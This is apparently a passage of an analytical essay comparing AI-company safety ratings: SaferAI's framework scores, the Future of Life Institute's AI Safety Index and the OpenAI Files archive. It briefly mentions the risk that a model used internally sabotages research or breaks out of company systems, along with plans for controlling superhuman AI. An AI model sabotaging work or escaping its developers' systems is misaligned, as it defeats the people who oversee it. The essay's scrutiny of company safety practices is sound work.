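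The text of the paper's first version mistakenly gave Microsoft G42's governance score of 42% and suggested that Microsoft's established corporate governance might explain it, although the table gives Microsoft 27%. SaferAI corrected this in a revised edition in March 2026, which also changed several scores. On analysis and evaluation, Meta went from 30% to 27% and Google DeepMind from 18% to 21%, which cut Meta's lead over Google DeepMind from 12 points to 6. A gap of a point or two means little, but no plausible rescoring would bring Cohere level with Anthropic.

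The March edition still rates the frameworks from October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), whose earlier editions drew on SaferAI's ratings, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks by June 2026. Some of the scores above therefore probably describe documents the companies have since replaced.

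### Good promises and good conduct

SaferAI scores what a company has written, so a company can score well on things it does badly. Amazon has the highest score for measures to protect model weights, 74%, after writing nearly three pages of details such as the encryption standards it uses. xAI wrote one vague sentence about "appropriate" security standards and got zero. Amazon's security may well be better than xAI's, but the scores only show that Amazon described its security more fully.

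The gap shows up in elicitation. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% and Anthropic 75% for explaining how their methods would match the efforts of a real attacker. Yet Stein-Perlman had noticed that METR got a much higher score on AI research tasks than Anthropic did with the same Anthropic model. Someone who read only the framework would not have known about this discrepancy.

xAI provides a case of a broken promise. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. In the December paper it still got 75% for its commitments to report risks publicly. Stelling and colleagues cite the Grok 4 release as evidence that commitments may not lead to action, and they accept that ratings like theirs could encourage "safetywashing", or looking safe on paper. But they have no criterion that would lower a company's score for breaking its word.

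A company can also lose points for being candid. SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's score for writing that it might take competitors' risks into account, though a company that reasoned the same way in private would have lost no points. Anthropic faces a similar problem with the third version of its framework, published in February 2026. It dropped its promise to pause development even if competitors carried on, and SaferAI's researchers praised it for explaining the decision at length. But none of the 65 criteria covers explaining changes, while a commitment to pause is worth 3.25% of the total. Anthropic's earlier promise had earned it 1.6 points, most of its lead over OpenAI.

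One criterion measures whether staff can speak up. Anthropic scored 90% on it. The company lets employees report breaches of its framework anonymously and has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. Google DeepMind and Meta scored zero. The criterion counts for less than 1% of the total, so giving staff no protection at all would barely lower a company's grade.

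SaferAI's researchers defend rating documents alone by arguing that reading one standard document per company is fairer to small developers, and that a framework is a continuing commitment, whereas a system card describes what a company did once. They also suggest that a weak framework may be evidence about the company itself, since a safety team that lacks the influence to get firm promises into a public document may also lack influence over decisions about models. That is plausible, but cautious lawyers could produce the same vague text at a company where the safety team is powerful.

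A better argument is that nobody can check a vague commitment, however much access they have. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once its model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, without defining the phrase. An auditor with every test result and internal email still could not tell whether the company had kept its word. Precise wording also lets an employee who sees something wrong point to the commitment that managers have broken, though it does not make the company keep its promises. Wording matters more now that California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice build on these documents, although a company that faces penalties for breaking its own rules has a new reason to write vague ones.

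Whether looseness is a fault depends on what a framework is for. If it is mainly meant to help a company learn to manage unfamiliar risks, managers need room to change their minds, and rigid rules could distort their judgement. If it is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account, wording such as "may" and "as appropriate" defeats that purpose. Stelling and colleagues don't say which purpose a framework should serve. They find that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn, although their criteria mostly measure how well frameworks support outside accountability.

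### Seven grades instead of 65 scores

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung had proposed a simpler approach, in which governments, academics and civil society would grade a framework from A to F on each of seven criteria. Two criteria cover effectiveness (credibility and robustness), three cover adherence (feasibility, compliance and empowerment), and two cover assurance (transparency and external scrutiny).

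SaferAI objects that a company cannot tell from a poor grade for "robustness" what to fix. SaferAI's own criteria divide robustness into specific things a company can add, such as safety margins, numerical thresholds and procedures for stress-testing its safeguards. But a company could add these one at a time and earn the points without producing a coherent plan. A judge grading the framework as a whole could mark it down for that, though another judge might disagree, and neither would have a checklist to support their grade.

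The rubric also makes adherence one of its three main headings, while SaferAI covers it mostly through its governance criteria. Adherence is closer to what the public wants to know. But a grader working from the framework alone can judge only whether the company has made compliance likely, and the three researchers did not use their rubric to grade any company.

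## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, above all AI. It does research and also campaigns. In March 2023, for example, it published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Since 2024 it has also run the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts give AI companies letter grades. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July and covers nine companies.

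Unlike SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute looks at almost everything a company does that bears on safety, including its research, lobbying and military contracts, and sends each company a questionnaire. In a two-page summary of the latest edition, the Institute says it wants comparable grades to create "reputational pressure" on companies to do better.

### How the panel reaches a grade

The Institute's staff choose the companies mainly by how capable their models are, and include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. For the summer 2026 edition they gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, in six domains:

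- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities, testing by outsiders, and rewards for people who report flaws.
- **Current harms** (9) covers scores on standard safety tests, user privacy, the marking of AI-generated content, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4) follows SaferAI's four dimensions of risk management.
- **Existential safety** (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and the monitoring of models that staff use internally.
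- **Governance and accountability** (4) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10) covers what a company publishes about its models, which voluntary commitments it has signed, and how it lobbies.

Some of this evidence comes from other watchdogs. SaferAI supplied material on the frameworks. For safety research, the staff took over the list of publications that Stein-Perlman had kept at AI Lab Watch until July 2025, extended it to the end of May 2026 and added companies he had not covered. By this count, Anthropic has published 46 relevant works, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9, Alibaba 4 and the other four companies none. Where the Index agrees with SaferAI or AI Lab Watch, it is partly because they share evidence.

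The staff sort everything into a grading sheet for each domain and send the sheets to seven volunteer reviewers. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford; and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Each sheet defines the letter grades. For safety frameworks, a B requires defined thresholds and oversight with only minor gaps, and an F means the company has no credible framework.

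Reviewers give each company one grade per domain and decide how much weight to give each indicator. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades to score each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. It publishes some of the reviewers' comments without names and keeps their individual grades confidential.

### The grades of July 2026

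| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | **Overall** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | **C+ (2.66)** |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | **C (2.28)** |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | **C (2.01)** |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | **D+ (1.32)** |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | **D- (0.88)** |
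| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | **D- (0.87)** |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | **F (0.65)** |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | **F (0.47)** |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | **F (0.33)** |

The companies did worst on existential safety. The report's summary correctly states that no company exceeds a C- there, but the best grade in its table is a D+. According to the reviewers, even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy", and they scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer criticised the companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) reported similar results for the previous edition, in which Meta, DeepSeek and xAI received some of the worst possible grades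 on existential safety.

The three leaders all got a C+ on risk assessment, and two reviewers thought OpenAI's testing covered the broadest range of risks. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. In such a trial, some participants attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with the model's help and others without it. This gives more direct evidence than a written test of the model's knowledge. Almost none of the companies had arranged a truly independent review of their safety tests.

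For current harms, the reviewers weighed good test results against what had happened in real use. They marked xAI down after reports that people had used its model Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. They also treated lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to suicides as a mark against OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the courts had not settled those claims.

### Why the letters don't add up

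The Institute converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale: 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 2.0 for a C, 1.0 for a D and 0 for an F. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus takes away 0.3. Anthropic's six letters therefore average:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

Yet its stated score is 2.66. Every one of the nine companies has a stated score above the average of its letter grades, by 0.06 (Google DeepMind) to 0.31 (Z.ai).

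The likely explanation is that the Institute rounds down. It does this with the overall grades, giving Anthropic a C+ for a 2.66 even though that score is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). If it treats the domains the same way, a C+ on risk assessment could stand for any score from 2.30 to just under 2.70. Anthropic's overall score could then be anywhere from 2.55 to just under 2.90, which includes 2.66. The other eight overall scores also fall within their ranges. Rounding to the nearest grade would not explain the scores, because Z.ai's overall score could then be at most 0.82, and it is 0.88. The Institute does not publish the unrounded domain scores, so outsiders cannot reproduce the 2.66 exactly.

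Rounding down is a legitimate convention, but it affects the main results. With rounding to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI a C+, xAI and DeepSeek would pass with a D-, and only Mistral would fail. One of the Institute's key findings is that inadequate safety is a global problem, because three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Two of those failures result from rounding down, though the scores still support the broader point that companies on all three continents do badly.

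The full report is also inconsistent about OpenAI's grade. Its tables list a C, while the text of the results section lists a C+ for the same score of 2.28.

### Four editions compared

These are the overall scores in every edition so far:

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
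| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The Institute marks OpenAI's move from C+ to C with a downward arrow. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI 2.31, just above the 2.30 needed for a C+, and the company has since lost 0.03 points. One reviewer's change of mind about one domain could account for the whole drop. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers OpenAI's grade by a full letter, the domain score falls by 0.2 and the overall score by a sixth of that, or 0.033.

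Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each received a C. OpenAI scored 0.27 points higher than Google DeepMind, however, and was 0.02 points short of a C+.

xAI's fall is far too large to explain in this way. It lost 0.52 points between the last two editions. Dropping a full letter in one domain costs a company only about 0.17 points overall, so xAI almost certainly lost ground in several. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. But xAI also failed to return the questionnaire, for the first time since the Index began, which left the reviewers with less to go on. Some of the fall may reflect its silence.

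DeepSeek's scores are harder to believe. They nearly tripled between the two 2025 editions and then fell by more than half, but the company never published a safety framework, and its conduct probably did not change that much. When reviewers have so little evidence about a company, they have to decide how to treat the gaps, and in 2026 they disagreed. Some found too little evidence to evaluate whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

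The Index has also changed over time. It covered six companies in 2024 and has added one in each edition since. Hardin (2025) announced the seven-company summer edition in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. In 2026 the Institute kept the 35 indicators from the previous winter and added two under current harms, on serious incidents and on military use. Trager joined the panel, which otherwise stayed mostly the same. The last two editions are therefore fairly comparable, but the first is a poor baseline for measuring progress.

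### Four weakened promises to pause

Axios led with the finding that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments. The Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which had once promised to hold back a model if it became too dangerous for their safeguards.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models outgrew its safety measures. The February 2026 version of that promise commits it to delay as needed, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead over competitors. Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its framework that it "would" put development or deployment on hold. In the second version, it wrote that its response "may" involve such a hold, and later versions contain no such commitment.

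In its old framework, Meta used the instruction "Stop" for models at its critical risk level and "Do not release" for those at its high risk level. In April 2026, Meta changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". SaferAI had rated Meta's earlier commitment to stop higher than any other company's.

The case against OpenAI is the weakest of the four. An earlier version of its framework allowed the release only of models rated medium risk or lower with safeguards in place. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promises to halt development of any model that reaches the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The two rules are hard to compare because one covers release and the other covers development, and the promise to halt is still in the framework. But OpenAI also wrote that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system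 without comparable safeguards, which loosens the framework.

Outsiders can make this kind of finding with confidence because the old and new texts are public. But the changes took place over more than a year. Of the four companies, only Anthropic and Meta made theirs after the winter 2025 edition, so the changes were not a sudden retreat in 2026.

Anthropic and the reviewers disagree about whether the companies were wrong to change their promises. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, and that strict measures by one company could be counterproductive. If its rivals carry on, a company that stops may lose its influence over how others build AI without making the world much safer. The reviewers answered that letting every company relax its rules whenever a competitor does leads to a race to the bottom. They want each company to treat its red lines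 as binding whatever the others do. The disagreement depends on whether a pause by one company would lead others to stop or merely let them overtake it, which nobody has tested.

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All three would require other leading developers, including those in China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify, and none offered to stop first. The proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

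Anthropic's retreat seems to have had little effect on its grades. One reviewer wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic still has the best grade for its framework, and its overall score is within 0.03 of its summer 2025 score. Because the reviewers choose their own weights and their grades are secret, readers cannot find out how many marked the company down for the retreat.

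### Asking the companies

The questionnaire is the only part of the Index that can bring out facts that are not already public. The Institute emailed it to the companies on April 20, 2026. It has 34 questions, most of them multiple choice: 16 on whistleblowing, 6 on outside testing before release, 3 on the use of models inside the company, and 9 on safety teams, frameworks and emergency plans. Companies may skip any question. The Institute publishes the answers in full and asks companies not to include anything confidential, so it learns only what they are willing to make public.

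Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the index's survey in 2026, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. xAI had answered in every earlier edition, including the previous winter's, when five of eight companies took part.

**Whistleblowing.** The Institute asks companies who can report a concern, what they can report, who investigates, and whether the company's contracts could deter people from speaking. On the list of options to tick, OpenAI left two boxes empty that matter to insider critics, one for protecting former employees and one for reports that the company has misled outsiders about its models or practices. OpenAI also disclosed that its confidentiality clauses can restrict some public statements, though not reports to regulators. Google DeepMind and Z.ai said nothing had changed since last year and skipped the section.

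Companies name the organisations that tested their latest model before release and describe any ties to them. OpenAI listed three testers with no financial ties to it: METR and the US and UK government institutes. OpenAI gives all its testers free use of its models for the work, which it does not count as a payment. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says the payment never depends on their conclusions. Both companies have the final say over what their model reports include about the results. Z.ai had commissioned no independent tests. Anthropic named the UK's AI Security Institute for hacking tests and otherwise referred readers to its published documents.

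A model can do harm before customers use it, for example by sabotaging research or breaking out of the company's systems. The Institute therefore asks companies whether outsiders finished their tests before staff began using the model widely. OpenAI answered that they finished afterwards. The reviewers considered this a serious gap and recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use first. The report describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the timing, but the printed answers show that a second company chose "before".

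The Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version of their model that they tested, which outsiders can rarely check. Google DeepMind gave the most useful answer, saying that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests and had not mentioned them in the model card's summary. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the version they tested. OpenAI's answer is missing because the Institute mistakenly printed Google DeepMind's reply, including the reference to Gemini, in OpenAI's column.

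The Institute does not check any of these answers. It admits that it has to assume official statements are true and calls this a significant limitation. Multiple-choice questions make this worse because a company can see which answer will look best. Outsiders cannot confirm, for instance, Google DeepMind's choice of "fully implemented" to describe its safety framework, or Z.ai's statement that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control.

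A company's admissions are better evidence than its flattering answers, since it has little reason to invent something that makes it look worse. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any authority if a model proves too dangerous to release under the company's own rules. But OpenAI drew criticism for some of its candid answers, while companies that skipped the same questions gave reviewers less to criticise. If this continues, companies will learn to leave awkward questions blank.

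Reviewers may learn little about how a company behaves from its answers about policy, even when those answers are accurate. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. They learned about the enforcement from other evidence.

### An advocacy group as examiner

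The Institute wants the companies to slow down, and it grades them partly on whether they agree. One indicator under information sharing is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's questionnaire. The domain has ten indicators and counts for a sixth of the overall score, so if a reviewer weighted them equally, each would count for about 1.7% of the total. That is a small share, but a company that thinks a ban would be a mistake can fairly object to losing any marks for not endorsing the statement.

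Some of the reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded and runs Encode, a youth-led group that lobbies for AI regulation. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, founded the organisation Evitable and initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. On the Index's web page, he calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

The Institute replies that it leaves the grading to the panel, whose members it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. This guards against financial interests better than against convictions, since someone who has argued for years that the companies are reckless may grade them harshly without a financial stake. The Institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". Still, a bias against the whole industry would lower every company's grade but might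 not change their order, so this objection applies less to the ranking than to the grades.

### Weights that nobody can see

Unlike SaferAI, the Institute does not use fixed weights, so a reader who disagrees with a grade cannot recalculate it. Two reviewers could both give Anthropic a B- for current harms, one because of its test results and the other because of its limits on military use.

The index's assessments can be uneven, as its treatment of military use shows. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026, and xAI and Mistral sought defence partnerships, but the reviewers explicitly weighed the subject only for Anthropic. They cited a reported link between its model and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the model. The company had earlier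 given up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use, and the reviewers credited it for its limits on domestic surveillance.

The reviewers also departed from the Institute's grading scale. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have all signed the same Chinese industry commitments, and none has published a safety framework. By the scale's definitions, all three should fail that domain, but only DeepSeek did. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, partly because the reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. That may be a sensible judgement, but a reader who relied on the definitions would wrongly conclude that the two companies have a framework.

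Fixed weights can produce silly results, whereas an expert can notice when a company has technically met an indicator without serving its purpose. The panel can also take a broken promise into account, which SaferAI's checklist cannot. The Institute accepts that using experts' judgement is in tension with treating companies consistently. It could keep the judgement and reduce the problem by publishing the spread of the reviewers' grades without their names. Readers could then tell whether a C means that every reviewer chose a C or that half chose a B and half a D.

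### Too many things in one grade

The overall grade combines bioweapon tests, privacy, lobbying and plans for superintelligence. Each of the six domains has equal weight, regardless of its importance. For a reader worried mainly about human extinction, or mainly about chatbots' effects on teenagers, five-sixths of the grade comes from outside the domain they care about most.

The averaging can also hide a failure. Anthropic's D+ on existential safety represents a score between 1.3 and 1.7. If that score fell to zero, Anthropic's overall score would drop by 0.22 to 0.28 points to about 2.4, still a C+. A company could therefore rank first without any plan for controlling the most dangerous systems it hopes to build.

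The index's breadth also has practical limits. The Institute left out the security of model weights because companies disclose so little about it. It warns that the current-harms domain probably understates the damage, since standard tests miss effects such as those of chatbots on mental health or education. It also admits that it often cannot tell whether a company is careless or just secretive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), published with the winter edition, attributes the gap between the leaders and the rest partly to limited disclosure.

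This problem is especially hard with Chinese companies, which work under binding national rules and publish fewer voluntary commitments than American ones. An American-style checklist can therefore make them look worse than they are. The Institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain to correct for this. The reviewers were only partly persuaded, and described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

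The domain grades avoid some of these problems because each covers a narrower subject. For example, they show that Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms but much worse on risk assessment, which can't be seen from its overall D-.

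## The OpenAI Files and where their evidence came from

On June 18, 2025, two American non-profits, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, an online archive of years of company documents, press reports and statements by former staff. They arranged this material into a case that OpenAI had drifted from its founding mission, but did not grade the company. AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute mostly judge companies on their policies, tests and research. The Files deal largely with whether OpenAI's leaders are honest and whom they answer to, and companies publish very little about either.

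### A campaign group with one employee

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project in early 2024. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* describes him as its only employee, and most campaign participants are volunteers. The name comes from the king whose touch turned everything to gold. Stuart Russell, a reviewer for the AI Safety Index, uses the myth to explain how a powerful AI with a badly chosen goal could cause a disaster.

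Johnston discusses how he applies the tactics of animal-rights watchdogs to AI companies in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. The Midas Project says on its website that it documents a broken promise or a weak safeguard, then rallies employees, customers and other groups to press the company until it gives way.

The group also runs Watchtower, which tracks changes to AI companies' policies, and the Seoul Tracker, which tracks whether the sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul have delivered them. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* carried the group's announcement of the first results in February 2025. OpenAI later subpoenaed the group, and the group later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

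The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the power of the largest technology companies. Its director, Sacha Haworth, wants lawmakers to treat OpenAI as warily as they have learned to treat those companies.

### What the archive holds

The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025) reports that Johnston had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent the last month turning it into a report. The report is more than 50 pages and 10,000 words long. According to the press release for the launch, the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it draws on over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, pointed out that much of the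 material had already appeared in the press.

The Files cover OpenAI's restructuring, chief executive Sam Altman's integrity, the company's transparency and safety, and its directors' conflicts of interest.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary, which the non-profit's board controlled, and capped investors' returns at no more than 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to restructure the subsidiary as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Under the original plan, the non-profit would have given up control. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 but still intended to remove the cap.

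The Files print the old and new promises side by side. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it had designed the subsidiary to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In 2024 it wrote that the new structure would require it to "balance" the interests of shareholders, other stakeholders and the public. Readers can check both quotations on OpenAI's website, and the wording clearly shows that the company's duties changed.

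### Ten findings and their origins

The archive summarises its case in twelve findings, three for each subject. The table below combines two that concern the same exit agreements. It omits the finding that the non-profit's control would be weaker than OpenAI made it look, because that is an argument about the plan's effects and has no single source. Each of the ten remaining entries can be traced to the original source of its evidence, which is often earlier than the article the Files cite.

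| Finding | Where the evidence came from | Insider needed? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI planned to remove the cap on investors' profits | Company pages | No |
| Investors pressed OpenAI to change its structure | Company page explaining the plan | No |
| Senior staff tried to remove Altman at each of the three main companies he has run | Press leaks | Yes |
| Altman repeatedly misled board members | Testimony of board members and executives | Yes |
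| Exit agreements threatened leavers' equity, and Altman signed papers that allowed this | Documents leaked by former employees | Yes |
| OpenAI rushed its safety tests | Press leaks | Yes |
| Staff described a reckless and secretive culture | Testimony of current and former employees | Yes |
| Directors had stakes in companies that benefit from OpenAI | Corporate disclosures and press research | No |
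| Altman played down his financial interest in OpenAI | His public statements and press research | No |
| No director announced stepping aside from the restructuring decision | Absence of any announcement | No |

Five of the ten entries needed an insider. None rests mainly on a court record, although The Verge lists legal complaints among the archive's sources. One or two of the classifications are debatable, since press research on a person's investments may include a tip from one of that person's colleagues.

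Every finding about restructuring and conflicts of interest came from public material, while every finding about Altman's honesty or OpenAI's safety work came from people inside the company. A company has to explain its structure to investors and regulators, and it usually announces its business partnerships, but a phone call between a chief executive and a director leaves no public record.

Public evidence also has gaps. OpenAI used to tell the US tax authorities that anyone could review its governing documents and conflict-of-interest rules, but later stopped allowing this. The last finding in the table therefore shows only that OpenAI announced no recusals, and directors could have recused themselves privately.

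### The exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024, in a passage that Willison (2024) and the Files both reproduce. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many people was probably worth millions of dollars.

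An outsider could hardly have discovered these terms. A watchdog might have noticed that people who left OpenAI rarely criticised it, but they could simply have been content. The terms stayed secret as long as everyone who knew them had signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, had given up his equity to avoid being bound by them, so he was free to speak about it. Jacob Hilton then wrote that he had signed when he left a little over a year earlier, "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (Fortune, 2024).

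Altman confirmed that the provision existed but said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he "did not know this was happening". Former employees then gave Vox the paperwork. One letter, signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, who ran the personnel department, required a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. In April 2023, Altman himself had signed the founding documents of the company that holds employees' equity. Those documents gave OpenAI wide powers to take equity back from former employees or stop them from selling it.

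Quartz concluded that the papers suggested Altman did know. They are strong evidence that he was responsible, but weaker evidence of what he knew, because chief executives often sign long legal documents without reading every clause. The Files accurately present both his denial and his signature, and leave readers to judge whether he knew.

OpenAI backed down within about a week of the first article. It began releasing most former employees from the ban on criticism, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was removing the clause from its exit paperwork and would never take away vested equity. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later raised the clauses in a letter to Altman. All of this happened about a year before the Files appeared. A few former employees and a reporter had brought about a change in OpenAI's conduct that can't clearly be credited to any rating.

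### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping its public promise, because the company published neither its total computing power nor the team's share. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. People familiar with the team then told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files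 reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures* reported that the Files include this broken promise.

The promise was loosely worded, however. OpenAI did not say how it would divide the computing power over the four years, so it could have kept the promise by providing 5% each year, or by providing almost nothing for three years and the rest in the fourth. The 20% was also a share of a fixed amount, the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year after that, it would have been eight times as large three years later, and the entire promised amount would have been 20% / 8 = 2.5% of it.

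OpenAI could therefore have argued in May 2024 that it still had three years left to provide the computing power. That argument became hard to sustain once the company closed the team that was supposed to use that computing power. Insiders revealed how little the team had received, but even they could not establish how much OpenAI owed it by any given date.

### A launch party before the tests

The third case concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Testers compressed its safety evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to a report in the Sun Journal. Staff expected the model to pass but objected that the company was treating its new testing procedure as an afterthought. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran the tests, and one source said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers had up to six months with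 the earlier GPT-4, according to a Windows Central article on later reports that OpenAI had shortened its testing again.

OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test major models before release, and according to this account it did. But only someone who was there could know that the company had set the date of the launch party first, which suggests that a bad test result was unlikely to delay the launch.

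### A change that outsiders caught alone

In March 2025, the Midas Project caught a change at Anthropic without help from inside the company. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page that tracked the company's voluntary commitments, no longer listed several it had made to the Biden White House, including one on sharing information about AI bias and discrimination. Commitments on sexual images made with AI were still there. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied publicly that the removal was unintentional, that the company still followed the commitments and that it was working on a fix (People of Color in Tech, 2025).

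Comparing the two versions of the page took almost no judgement, as with xAI's altered system card, and in this case it prompted a senior executive to respond. But the comparison could not show why the text had changed. Clark called the change a mistake, while a sceptic might suspect that Anthropic was adjusting to the Trump administration, and the two versions are consistent with both explanations. Someone who had worked on the page could probably have easily said which explanation was right.

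### What compiling adds

Johnston called the Files "an archival project", and that is much of their value. Leike's criticism was a post on X, and the exit agreements were a news story that most people forgot within months. The Files put this material in one place, with dates and links, so a legislator or a new reporter can find it without already knowing what to look for. They also put it in context. OpenAI was asking the public to trust its board with a major restructuring, and former directors' accusations that Altman had misled them are relevant to that request.

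The archive can also reveal patterns. Complaints that Altman was deceptive carry more weight when they come from different workplaces, years apart, than when they come from one company, where they might reflect a personal quarrel. The Files report that senior employees at his first start-up, Loopt, twice urged its board to remove him, that he was forced out of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and that OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023.

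How much two hundred sources add depends on how many independent witnesses they draw on. Many stories about OpenAI's leadership concern the same few days in November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then took him back after a staff revolt. The writer and researcher Gwern keeps a bibliography on OpenAI that lists a long series of these stories. Several probably relied on the same few directors and executives, so a reader who finds Sutskever's doubts in a newspaper, a magazine and a book may count them as three pieces of evidence.

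Compiling also doesn't uncover new private facts, so the size of such an archive depends partly on how many people have left a company angry and free to talk. A company with more loyal staff, or one where everyone who left had signed an exit agreement, would have a much smaller archive even if it behaved worse.

### Fairness to OpenAI

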